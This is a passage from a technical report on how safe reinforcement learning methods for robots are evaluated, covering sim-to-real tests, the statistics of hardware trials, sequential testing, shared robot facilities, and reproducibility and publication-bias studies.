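Here v is the variance of the predictions, summed over the state variables, and λ sets the degree of pessimism. The policy must keep this higher cost within the limit. In states where the simulators agree, the cost barely changes. Where they disagree, such as when a robot is close to losing its balance, the cost rises substantially, so the policy learns to avoid those actions. A stricter limit would instead make the policy equally cautious everywhere.

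With this term, the policies met the limit on both physical robots. On the car, they also did the task better than the policies without the term, which drove faster and often overshot the target. On the Go1, policies with and without the term followed commands about equally well. As and colleagues varied the number of simulators per prediction in three simulated tasks and found that eight were enough. The extra computing time was small.

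The comparison with domain randomisation is fair in one important respect, because setting λ to zero turns SPiDR into that method. The comparison with RAMU, an earlier robust method, is much weaker. With RAMU, the Go1 followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell over in the rest, but As and colleagues ran RAMU with default settings and without domain randomisation. They acknowledge that combining RAMU with domain randomisation might work better.

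The paper describes the transfer as "zero-shot", meaning that the policy needs no experience on the real robot. Each policy was trained without such experience, but As and colleagues used the real robots to choose λ. They start with a high value and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first value is high enough, every trial may be safe, but choosing such a value requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is. Parikh and colleagues similarly write that sim-to-real methods, among which they cite SPiDR, assume a known bound on the simulator's error.

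The theorem behind SPiDR has the same gap. It guarantees safety if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error, but variance between simulators is only a stand-in for that error. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions can match and all be wrong. As and colleagues have some evidence that the method can still work in this case. None of their training simulators for the car modelled the forces between tyre and ground, but SPiDR was still the only method to meet the limit in the simulator that did. This is probably because the penalty made the car drive more slowly, which also reduces the effect of the missing forces. The penalty might not protect against an omitted effect that matters at low speed, such as a delay in the brakes.

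### What simulation is good for

The greatest advantage of simulated tests is that researchers can repeat them exactly. They can test two methods with the same starting positions, hazards and random disturbances, which is impossible on a physical machine because its battery and tyres change from one trial to the next. Simulation also makes it practical to use many seeds. Ten million training steps took Zhou and colleagues about seven hours in simulation and 19 days on the full physical system. At those speeds, ten seeds would take about three days in simulation and more than six months on the physical system.

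A simulator is also the only acceptable place to study some failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls a power grid and switches several circuit breakers without allowing for the time that real breakers need, which could cause a short circuit and a fire. In simulation, a team can cause this failure repeatedly, find out what leads to it and change the controller.

A simulated ranking of methods is a reasonable guide to which ones to test on real machines, but it is a poor substitute for those tests. Researchers sometimes defend simulation by arguing that the ranking carries over to real machines even if the exact costs do not. This is plausible when the methods are similar and the gap between simulation and reality affects them equally, but the ranking does not always carry over. Policies trained with and without SPiDR's penalty all met the limit in simulation,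 and differences in safety appeared only on the robots. In drone racing, the order of the lap times reversed between the simple model and the physical drone.

Simulation provides its strongest evidence when it refutes a claim. A simulator usually offers exact sensors, no delay, an exact count of unsafe events and as much training as the budget allows. If a method is supposed to keep any robot within a cost limit and fails under those conditions, we can reject the claim without testing a physical robot. The safety layer's results on the Ant and CPO's failure in Safety Gym are both refutations of this kind. A failure in simulation is weaker evidence against a method meant for one particular machine, because it may come from bad tuning or from unrealistic contact forces in the simulator, and the real robot may have friction that steadies it.

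Teams without a robot can make the test harder by training a policy in one simulator and testing it in another whose physics it has never encountered. In six tasks, As and colleagues did this with changes such as a heavier body, a longer pole or realistic tyres. Policies trained with domain randomisation exceeded the safety limit in all six, and then on both physical robots. The simulated tests had correctly predicted the failures on the robots, and they took a few hours on one graphics card.

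## Trials on real hardware

A policy that exceeds a safety limit in a simulator it wasn't trained in will probably exceed it on the robot too, but a policy that stays within the limit in simulation may still fail on the robot. Only repeated trials on the robot can show how often it fails.

### What a physical trial costs

A simulator resets an episode by restoring values in memory, but on a physical robot someone has to put the obstacles back, check that nothing has bent and stand near the stop button. According to *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), each real attempt takes time, equipment, energy, supervision and resets, and a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot partway through the task, unable to continue as planned.

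The hardware also limits the number of trials. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPSer*, taught robot hands to spin pens and tested each of ten tasks 50 times. For three slower tasks they also measured how long the hand could keep going, but with five runs per task, partly because the motors heated up after 20 to 30 minutes. They abandoned another variant because its forceful movements destabilised the hardware. They disclose this, but it points to a general bias in hardware evidence, which is most likely to leave out the behaviour that would damage a robot.

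Trials on real hardware also take a lot of human labour. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of research on multi-fingered robot hands, cites a comparison of one general-purpose policy with competing policies that took over 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of human work, or about two and a half minutes per trial. Automation reduces this labour when the task is simple. The survey also cites an automated test station with a basic gripper that ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed a person only three times.

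Hardware trials pose a further problem in safe reinforcement learning because measuring safety during training means letting a half-trained policy control the robot, and some of the unsafe events the team counts will be real collisions.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes n trials without an unsafe event. If every trial independently has probability p of an unsafe event, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

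(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The approximation is good once n reaches 20 or so.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty trials without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of one in eight, though that many trials would look thorough in most papers. Lowering the upper bound on the accident rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 accident-free trials. At two and a half minutes each, that is 125 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work, for one policy on one task. At a rate of one in a thousand, a delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day would still have an accident every ten days on average.

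A single failure makes the bound noticeably worse. With one failure in 50 trials it rises from 5.8% to 9.1%.

The pen-spinning results show that enough trials to reject a policy can be too few to show that one is safe. Before any correction on the real hand, policies from a carefully calibrated simulator failed all 50 trials on every task. By the same formula, their success rate on each task was at most 5.8%, which is low enough to reject them without more trials. After training with real data, the hand succeeded in all 50 trials on six of the tasks. That result is impressive for pen spinning, where a failure usually means a dropped pen, but 50 successful trials would be far too few if a failure meant an injured bystander.

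Videos are weaker evidence still, because the team chooses them after seeing the outcome. If a policy fails half the time, its developers need two takes on average to film a clean run, and the video looks the same as one of a policy that fails once in a hundred runs. O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, complains of labs reporting only the successful grasps. A video shows that the robot can do the task, but to learn how often it fails, a reader needs the number of attempts, including those made before the camera was running.

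### Trials that share a cause

The formula assumes independent trials, and physical trials often aren't. Suppose the laboratory floor is dusty one day in ten, and a walking robot always falls on those days and never on others. Its failure rate over many days is 10%. If the team runs all 50 trials on one day, it has a 90% chance of seeing no falls and reporting an upper bound of 5.8%. If the 50 trials were independent, the chance of seeing no falls would be 0.5%.

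A rough correction replaces n with an effective number of trials. For sessions of m trials whose outcomes have correlation ρ within a session,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 50 trials, run in five sessions of ten, produce no failures. If the correlation between outcomes within a session is ρ = 0.3, the trials are equivalent to 13.5 independent ones, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 20%. If every session succeeds or fails as a whole (ρ = 1), they are equivalent to five independent trials, and the bound is 45%.

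*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) evaluates policies on a robot arm that moves objects between two bins. Each episode contains many placements, which share a starting layout, lighting and other conditions. Treating the placements as independent gives confidence intervals that are too narrow, so Arkhangelskiy resamples whole episodes. Changes in conditions between sessions can also affect results more than the choice of policy does. Moving a bin from one side of the camera to the other changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between that policy and its closest rival.

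The remedy is to spread trials over days, operators and layouts, and to alternate between the policies in random order. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, the operator didn't know which model was running. Even with these precautions, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. For example, Liu and colleagues reasonably started each pen-spinning trial from a position within the policy's intended range, but their trials don't show what happens outside it.

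### How many trials papers report

Abuelsamen's survey covers 113 papers with methods for controlling robot hands, of which 89 include trials on a real robot. Nineteen of the 89 don't state the number of trials. Another 39 give the number for each task or condition, most commonly 10, with a median of 15. The rest give only a total or a count whose basis is unclear. Abuelsamen used a language model to help extract the data and warns that a missed value looks the same as an absent one, so some of the 19 may have stated a count.

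Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested vision-language-action models on real robots. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Both surveys cover robot learning broadly, and most of the papers in them make no claim about safety, but the surveys do show what reviewers accept as a hardware experiment.

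Small samples make it hard to rank methods as well as to certify one. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, found that robot-learning papers typically omit statistical analysis and often leave out details such as success criteria and failure modes. According to Abuelsamen, one of their examples compares two policies over 20 trials each. Even with a difference of 18 percentage points, the policy that looks worse still has more than a one in ten chance of being the better one.

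For safety, the numbers need to be much larger, because the events are rarer. Arkhangelskiy's own benchmark illustrates this, though its purpose was to compare speed and reliability. The operator could stop the robot if it did something dangerous, and the share of episodes with a safety stop was as follows:

| Model | Episodes | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 151 | 2.0% |
| OpenPI | 165 | 4.2% |
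| GR00T | 165 | 4.2% |
| SmolVLA | 118 | 18.6% |

SmolVLA is clearly the worst, but this benchmark has too few trials to determine which of the other three models is the safest, even though it has several times more than most papers. ACT's measured stop rate is about half of OpenPI's, based on only three stops for ACT and seven for OpenPI. Their 95% intervals overlap a great deal, running from 0.7% to 5.7% for ACT and from 2.1% to 8.5% for OpenPI. If the true rates were 2% and 4%, a study would need about 1,140 episodes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

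### Unsafe events during three-hour training sessions

At least one recent hardware experiment in safe reinforcement learning is much better designed than a video or a few test runs. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. They did the training on the arm itself.

Their method checks every action before the arm carries it out. A network called the safety critic estimates the risk that the action will lead to a violation, and also how uncertain that estimate is. It does both in one pass, by producing a probability distribution over the risk that is wide where the training data contained few similar cases. A recovery policy takes over if either number is too high:

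override if risk ≥ 0.65 or uncertainty ≥ 0.45

The recovery policy had learned in advance from 200 examples in which a person steered the arm away from a near failure.

Shithil and Liu trained each of six methods in three independent three-hour sessions, counted unsafe events throughout, and then tested each final policy 50 times. This took 54 hours of training and 900 test runs.

| Method | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
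|---|---|---|
| SERL (no safety mechanism) | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 56 ± 7 |
| SAC (no safety mechanism) | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 49 ± 4 |
| SAC with a constraint penalty | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 37 ± 6 |
| SQRL-style recovery | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 35 ± 3 |
| SEVI, using risk only | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 32 ± 5 |
| SEVI | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 15 ± 4 |

SEVI had 57% fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style method, which also switches to a recovery policy when it predicts danger. This is a good comparison because both methods use the same recovery policy and differ only in what triggers it. Without the uncertainty check (second-to-last row), SEVI did about as well as SQRL, so nearly all of the improvement comes from overriding actions for which the critic's estimates are uncertain.

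Shithil and Liu describe the ± figures as standard deviations between runs, but that can't be right for all their results. They tested each policy 20 times in simulation, so every success rate is a multiple of 0.05. Five such rates that average 0.52 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.02, but the paper gives 0.01 for one such case. The figures may be standard errors. If so, the difference between 35 and 15 unsafe events is still four times its standard error, and the conclusion holds.

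Training averaged one event every 12 minutes, with 15 in three hours. That rate may be tolerable for an arm plugging in a connector, where an event is a hard push or a brush against the motherboard, but few people would accept it from a robot working beside them. Shithil and Liu state that their method doesn't guarantee zero violations.

The count also excludes the 50 successful and 50 failed runs, collected before training began, that the team used to set the two thresholds. Those 50 failures outnumber the 45 unsafe events in SEVI's three sessions. A team can reuse the data in later sessions on the same task, so collecting it might be worthwhile, but a new task would need new failures.

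The hardware evidence covers only one task on one arm. The results include unsafe events during training but only success rates for the final policies, so they don't show how many of the final failures (17% of test runs) were unsafe. Under normal conditions, the safety critic detected 82% of the runs that ended in a violation, but it detected only 57% when the team added distracting objects and rearranged the cables.

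### Many trials of one policy

Three sessions per method are few, but they are far better than one. The uncertainty in a measured success rate has two sources, differences between training runs and chance in the individual trials. With R training runs and n trials of each resulting policy, the variance of the average is

σ² / R + p(1 − p) / (Rn)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and p the success rate. More trials shrink only the second term. Take p = 0.8 and σ = 0.1. A team that trains once and tests 150 times has a standard error of 0.105. If it trains three times and tests each policy 50 times, the number of trials is the same and the standard error is 0.066.

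Which design is better depends on the claim. Liu and colleagues ran their 50 pen-spinning trials per task with the same trained policy, which measures how reliable that policy is. This is useful to someone about to install the policy, but not to another laboratory that wants to know what to expect from training its own. Most safe reinforcement learning papers propose a training method, so they need several physical training runs, or at least several trained policies tested on the robot.

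*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) provides a more typical hardware test. During training in simulation, a filter based on a control barrier function corrects unsafe actions, and each correction reduces the policy's reward. The aim is for the policy to learn to act safely so that the robot can run without the filter.

The simulated evidence is extensive. In 1,000 random layouts, a point had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall:

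| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy did learn much of the filter's behaviour. But removing the filter raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, and without the filter it was hardly better than a policy trained with the penalty alone. (The gap between those two was larger, at 91.7% against 87.6%, in the tests with random disturbances to the motion.)

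Yang and colleagues then ran policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without further training. The robot walked around obstacles even when the operator's command would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs made of wooden pallets. It also managed 30 cm steps, but caught its feet and stumbled on them when running a policy trained without their method. Outdoors, it climbed concrete stairs of two sizes. The paper documents these trials with photographs and plots of the robot's path and its distance from the obstacles, but doesn't report the number of attempts or the failure rate.

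These tests show that the behaviour transfers to a real humanoid, which was far from certain, but they are very weak evidence for the paper's claim that the robot climbs stairs "safely in real-world settings". If the humanoid failed as often as the simulated point did without its filter, there would still be a 47% chance that ten attempts in a row would all succeed. The team could have made the evidence much stronger by publishing a tally of the attempts it had already made.

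### Getting more from each trial

A team that fixes the number of trials in advance will often run more than it needs. With an ordinary statistical test, it can't simply stop once the result looks clear, because checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Sequential tests allow for this. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one that works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it changes to

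X_new = X_old · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is the size of the bet. All three are between 0 and 1. The team can adjust ξ before each trial, using only the results of earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, eight pairs in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails would be enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26.

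Snyder and colleagues applied several such tests to existing data from five household tasks, for which another team had run 500 hardware trials. When each trial was scored as a success or a failure, the tests needed 16–25% fewer trials. With partial credit for each completed step of a task, they needed about 45% fewer. On an apple-cutting task, success-or-failure scores did not distinguish the two policies after 50 trials of each, but partial-credit scores did after 29.

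The test helps less when unsafe events are rare. If the old policy has an accident in 4% of trials and the new one in 2%, about 94% of pairs have the same outcome and leave X unchanged. Even with the best fixed bet, the test would take roughly 860 pairs on average. One way round this, similar to partial credit, is to record how close each trial came to an accident, for example the peak contact force or the smallest distance to a person. Such a score varies from trial to trial, but it would have to predict real accidents, and a policy that keeps a slightly larger average distance could still have more collisions.

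Sequential tests also require independent trials under constant conditions, as Snyder and colleagues stress. The tests can't correct for a condition that all the trials share, such as a dusty floor.

Another approach adds simulated trials to a small number of physical ones. Abuelsamen describes a method by Badithela and colleagues that runs some trials both on the robot and in a simulator, from matching starting conditions, and uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated results:

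estimate = (average of all simulated trials) + (average of real − simulated over the matched trials)

The correction removes the simulator's bias, but it saves physical trials only if the differences between matching simulated and real results vary less than the real results do. When the failure rates in simulation and reality are about equal, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between matching trials. Abuelsamen reports savings of up to a quarter of the hardware trials when the correlation is high, and none when it is close to zero.

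This condition is hard to meet for safety, because the simulator has to fail in the same trials as the robot. If the simulator shows no failures, every difference between the real and simulated results equals the real result, and the simulated trials add no information. Policies that meet a safety limit in simulation but break it on the robot, as happened with domain randomisation in the experiments by As and colleagues, are therefore the hardest to evaluate this way. Snyder and colleagues add that current methods of this type estimate the performance of one policy and don't address comparisons between two.

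### Shared robots

Many research groups don't own a suitable robot, and a shared facility can spread the cost. *Using the Real Robots*, a guide for entrants to the Real Robot Challenge, describes an early facility of this kind. Entrants tested their code in simulation and then submitted it to a cluster of robots, where it ran automatically on whichever robot was free. They could then download recordings of every action and observation.

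Newer facilities mostly test general-purpose policies for robot arms. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is an online service that evaluates submitted policies on physical robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of evaluators at seven institutions, who compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. This covers a wider range of rooms, objects and lighting than any single laboratory could offer, so the results depend less on conditions that many trials share. Arkhangelskiy points out that neither project reports confidence intervals for its rankings. However, RoboArena's data are public, and Snyder and colleagues reanalysed the results for four of its policies. They could tell all four apart after 1,419 trials.

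The largest plan so far is RoboColosseum, a collaboration with Hugging Face. O’Shei reported in November 2026 that it would offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 robots in 140 environments, and publish every trial, including the failures. Spread evenly, that is about 71 hours per environment, or 4,300 one-minute trials. If a single policy ran all the trials in an environment without failing, that would be enough to show that its failure rate there was below one in a thousand.

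Publishing the failures may matter more for safety than the number of hours. Most facilities score whether the robot completed its task, but with recordings of every trial, other researchers could also count collisions, dropped objects and excessive forces. A shared facility is less suited to measuring safety during training. SEVI needed nine hours on one arm for three training runs, with unsafe events throughout, and the owner of a shared robot has good reason to refuse a policy that is still learning to avoid collisions.

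## Reproducibility studies and surveys of published work

Individual examples don't show how common weak baselines and limited hardware trials are. Measuring that requires reviewing a whole literature, judging every paper by the same rules and rerunning some of the experiments. Two researchers at Princeton did this for research that uses machine learning to predict fluid flow. Their study is the closest model for a similar review of safe reinforcement learning, though the two fields differ in important ways.

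### 76 claims to beat a standard solver

Engineers predict how air or water will move by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and speed change over space and time. The standard numerical methods divide space into a grid and compute an approximate solution. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Since 2016, many articles have claimed that a neural network can produce a solution faster.

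McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard method on a fluid-related equation. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 reported that the learned solver was faster, four reported that it was slower, and two reported similar or mixed results.

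They checked each of the 76 claims against two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many articles instead compared a less accurate network's running time with that of the very accurate solver that had produced the training data. But a standard solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. On a two-dimensional grid, making the cells twice as wide leaves a quarter as many of them and often allows time steps twice as long, so the solver runs about eight times faster. Doing this three times makes it about 500 times faster. A network that is only as accurate as the solver on the coarse grid is therefore credited with a speed-up that the solver could also have achieved.

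The second rule is to compare with a method that is efficient for the equation being solved. Some standard methods are orders of magnitude slower than the best one, and choosing an efficient one takes expertise.

Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule: 41 broke the rule on equal accuracy and 25 broke the rule on efficient methods, including six that broke both. Two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The grades are the judgement of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, but they were lenient and passed an article if they were unsure. Nine of the ten most cited articles had a weak baseline. The fair articles also tended to report smaller improvements.

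McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine cases the new baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. Five of the ten were:

| Equation | Published result for the learned solver | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (most cited article) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
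| Fluid flow in two dimensions (another article) | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection (a substance carried along by a flow) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation (a simplified model of flow) | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation (used to compute pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The rate of seven reversals in ten articles should not be applied to the whole literature, because the ten were mostly highly cited articles on equations in one or two dimensions with simple geometry, where a good standard method is easiest to find. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of reversals would run from about 35% to 93%.

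### Results that nobody reports

A literature can also be misleading because failures go unreported. In a random sample of articles on learned solvers, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 whose abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these abstracts, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative results.

A close reading of the articles showed several ways a weak result could look strong. Some articles gave running times for only some equations, or highlighted only the equation on which the network did best. Three compared the network with a strong baseline in the body and a weaker one in the abstract.

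One of McGreivy and Hakim's tests used physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), a popular technique that is much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. They argue that anyone who uses a PINN this way knows it is slow. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods, 61 (80%) mentioned efficiency in the abstract, compared with five (8%) in a random sample of 60 PINN articles.

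This gap overstates the bias. The 76 articles were selected because they compared speeds and claimed to be faster, which excluded any article that did not report speed. Seven of the PINN articles mentioned efficiency, and five of those seven (71%) did so in the abstract, which is close to 80%. The evidence for bias is that the other 53 did not mention efficiency at all. Some researchers may have been hiding a bad result, but others may have thought it too well known to repeat. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but no proof.

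### What carries over to safe reinforcement learning

In safe reinforcement learning, the rule on equal accuracy would mean comparing returns at equal cost, or at least among policies that respect the same cost limit. A policy that earns more reward by spending more time in hazards is like a solver that runs faster because it uses a coarser grid. The rule on efficient methods would mean comparing against a competent, properly tuned baseline, including a conventional controller where one exists.

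The incentives are similar too. McGreivy and Hakim mostly blame "researcher degrees of freedom", a social science term for the many choices about test problems, settings and measures that a team can revise after seeing the results. They stress that well-meaning researchers make these choices, in a field that rewards new methods that outperform existing ones. Safe reinforcement learning offers at least as many choices, since a team also picks the cost limit, the robots and when in training to measure safety.

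Errors this large are less likely in safe reinforcement learning. A claimed speed-up has no upper limit, so a bad baseline can inflate it a thousandfold, but return in a navigation task has a practical ceiling. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained a method that ignores safety on a Point robot's Goal task. It earned a return of 27.5, so no safe method could claim to do a thousand times better than a rival on that task.

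Correcting a comparison is also harder in safe reinforcement learning than in numerical analysis. A numerical analyst can coarsen a grid and rerun the solver in minutes, but measuring a rival method's return at a different cost usually means retraining it with a new cost limit and several seeds. The results are noisier, so a single rerun provides weaker evidence than it does for a solver.

The 79% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for safe reinforcement learning, and in one respect the comparison makes the younger field look better than it is. McGreivy and Hakim excluded any article that compared its network only with other networks, so the fluid articles they counted had all made a comparison with established methods, though often badly. A review of safe reinforcement learning with the same rule would leave out every paper that has no conventional controller among its baselines.

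### Publication bias and the number of seeds

Even if every team compares its methods fairly, the published results will be too optimistic if only successful teams publish. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha studied this problem in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024), which covers research that uses machine learning to detect brain disorders from scans or speech. In the published studies, accuracy fell as the number of patients rose, although learning from more patients should improve a program's accuracy, or at least not reduce it.

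Their explanation combines two effects, both of which are strongest in small studies. Researchers who reuse the same small test set while developing a program gradually fit the program to it. Small studies also produce more scattered results, and the lucky ones are more likely to appear in print. Saidi and colleagues describe the accuracy measured with n patients as

y = A + αn^β + w

A is the accuracy the program would reach with unlimited data. Since α and β are negative, the second term lowers accuracy in small studies and shrinks as n grows. The last term, w, is random, with a mean of ζ/√n to account for fitting to the test set and a standard deviation of c/√n to account for luck. A team publishes only if y exceeds some threshold. Fitting this model to the published results gives an estimate of A that accounts for this selection.

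Saidi and colleagues first showed that the method recovers the right curve from artificial data. They then compared its estimates with large studies that had appeared later:

| Disorder, detected from brain scans | Estimated limit on accuracy (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84–0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70–0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
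| Autism | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

The first two large studies fall within the intervals. For autism, the large study did worse than even the corrected estimate. The model may also overestimate the effect of publication bias, because larger datasets tend to combine patients from more hospitals and scanners, which makes the task harder.

In reinforcement learning, the number of seeds plays a similar role to the number of patients. Suppose that many teams test new methods that are no better than the baseline, and a team publishes only if its method comes out ahead. If returns vary between seeds with standard deviation s and each method gets n seeds, the average published improvement is

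√(2/π) · s · √(2/n) ≈ 1.13 s/√n

The published improvements would average 0.65s with three seeds and 0.36s with ten, even though none of the methods is any better. For a return of about 20 with s = 3, those averages are 10% and 5%.

This suggests a test that requires no simulator. One could plot the improvements reported in a few hundred safe reinforcement learning papers against the number of seeds each paper used. If papers with fewer seeds tend to report larger improvements, selection is a likely reason. The result would be easier to interpret than the one for brain scans, because adding seeds does not make the task harder. It would still not be conclusive, since careful teams may both use more seeds and choose better baselines.

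### Counting simulation-only studies

It is easier to count how many papers test on hardware than to judge whether their baselines are good. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (Gupta, 2025) reviewed 79 peer-reviewed studies, from 2020 to 2024, of software changes meant to reduce robots' energy use. Of these, 41 (51.9%) tested only in simulation and 20 (25.3%) combined simulation with physical tests. The other 18 (22.8%) fell into neither group.

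Gupta used GPT-4 to label each paper three times, with differently worded instructions, and kept the majority label. Gupta also checked about a tenth of the papers by hand at each automated step. The initial search covered only papers with certain words in the title, and Gupta then followed their references and citations. A few labels may be wrong, but many would have to be wrong in the same direction to change the conclusion that simulation-only evidence is common.

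The share of papers with no trials on a real robot varies a lot within robotics. In Abuelsamen's survey of methods for robot hands, it was only 24 of 113. The share in safe reinforcement learning may be closer to that in the energy studies, or higher, because a team that measures unsafe events on hardware has to let some of them happen, whereas measuring energy use with a meter poses no risk to the robot.

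### Six recent papers

The following six papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the kinds of evidence offered for new safe reinforcement learning methods. They come from individual leads, not a systematic search, so they can't show how common any practice is.

Three of them appeared earlier in this report: SEVI, the robot arm that plugs in a USB connector (Shithil and Liu); SteinGate, which monitors the whole distribution of costs (Chemingui and colleagues); and the multiplier rule that estimates and cancels disturbances (Zhang and colleagues). The other three are new. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) learns a model of the plant, draws many versions of it that fit the data, and accepts a policy only if it meets the cost limit in all of them. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and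 colleagues, 2026) generates each action by gradually removing noise from a random one, using reward and cost as a guide. SPOWL (Latyshev and colleagues) switches between a learned policy and short plans made with a learned model.

| Paper | Simulated systems | Rival methods | Settings of the rivals | Seeds | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shithil and Liu | two manipulation tasks | four, including their own version of the closest rival | not described | 5 (3 on hardware) | robot arm, all methods |
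| Vignola and colleagues | pendulum, cart-pole | ActSafe and variants of their own method | set-up from the ActSafe paper | 5 (3 on hardware) | race car, own method and a variant |
| Chemingui and colleagues | six robots | four, from OmniSafe and public code | core settings shared by all methods | 6 | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | at least four robots | two multiplier rules, from OmniSafe | one configuration shown for each | 5 | none |
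| Cheng and colleagues | Safety Gym robots and robots with speed limits | five learned methods | not described | not stated | none |
| Latyshev and colleagues | four robots | five learned methods | one rival run at two cost limits | not stated | none |

(The entries describe each paper's main text. Some appendices add further tasks and comparisons.)

In all six papers, the researchers who proposed the new method also ran the methods it was compared with, and none of the main comparisons includes a conventional controller. The six are not a random sample, so the table shows only that a paper can have these features and still be typical enough to draw no comment. If they were a random sample, one could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 61% of such papers lack a conventional controller in their main comparison, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05.

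Some papers use stronger rival methods than the phrase "self-authored baseline" suggests. Yarden As and Andreas Krause, two of the researchers behind ActSafe, are also on the team of Vignola and colleagues, so they know how ActSafe works and have a reason to run it properly. On the physical race car, however, the team compared the new method only with a variant that applied the cost limit to the average prediction instead of to every version of the model. The variant had higher costs during training, which shows that the stricter requirement helps. The test can't show whether the method is safer on a real car than ActSafe or any other rival.

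### Headline figures and the tables behind them

The same papers also show how the claims in a paper can drift away from its data. Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that their method reduces the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by 89% and the average cost by 67%. The figures match one row in a test of different settings, in which the method controlled a simulated racing car:

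| Measure | PID rule | New method, best setting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 79.25% | 20.43% | 74% |
| Size of violations | 23.88 | 2.50 | about 90% |
| Average cost | 46.44 | 15.42 | 67% |

Across the two tasks and four training algorithms in the main results, the new method reduced average cost by 2% to 47% compared with the PID rule, with a median of 22%. The abstract is accurate because it says "up to" 67%, but a reader who remembers that number will expect about three times the typical benefit. The 67% figure also compares the best of several settings of the new method with a single setting of the old one.

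An abstract can easily include the worst result as well as the best. Shithil and Liu report in theirs that SEVI reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% across three tasks, compared with the competing recovery-based method.

Chemingui and colleagues have a more serious mismatch. They measure the share of episodes near the end of training that respect the cost limit, and the average return in those episodes. Their text says that SteinGate consistently achieves a higher return by this measure than Sauté and Simmer, a variant of Sauté that adjusts the safety budget during training. Their table agrees for the two circling tasks but not for the two Goal tasks:

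| Method | Point Goal: episodes within the limit | Point Goal: return | Car Goal: episodes within the limit | Car Goal: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.21 | 26% | 22.86 |
| Sauté | 56% | 14.26 | 58% | 17.54 |
| Simmer | 86% | 12.33 | 70% | 15.62 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.77 | 100% | 12.65 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.68 | 100% | 3.23 |

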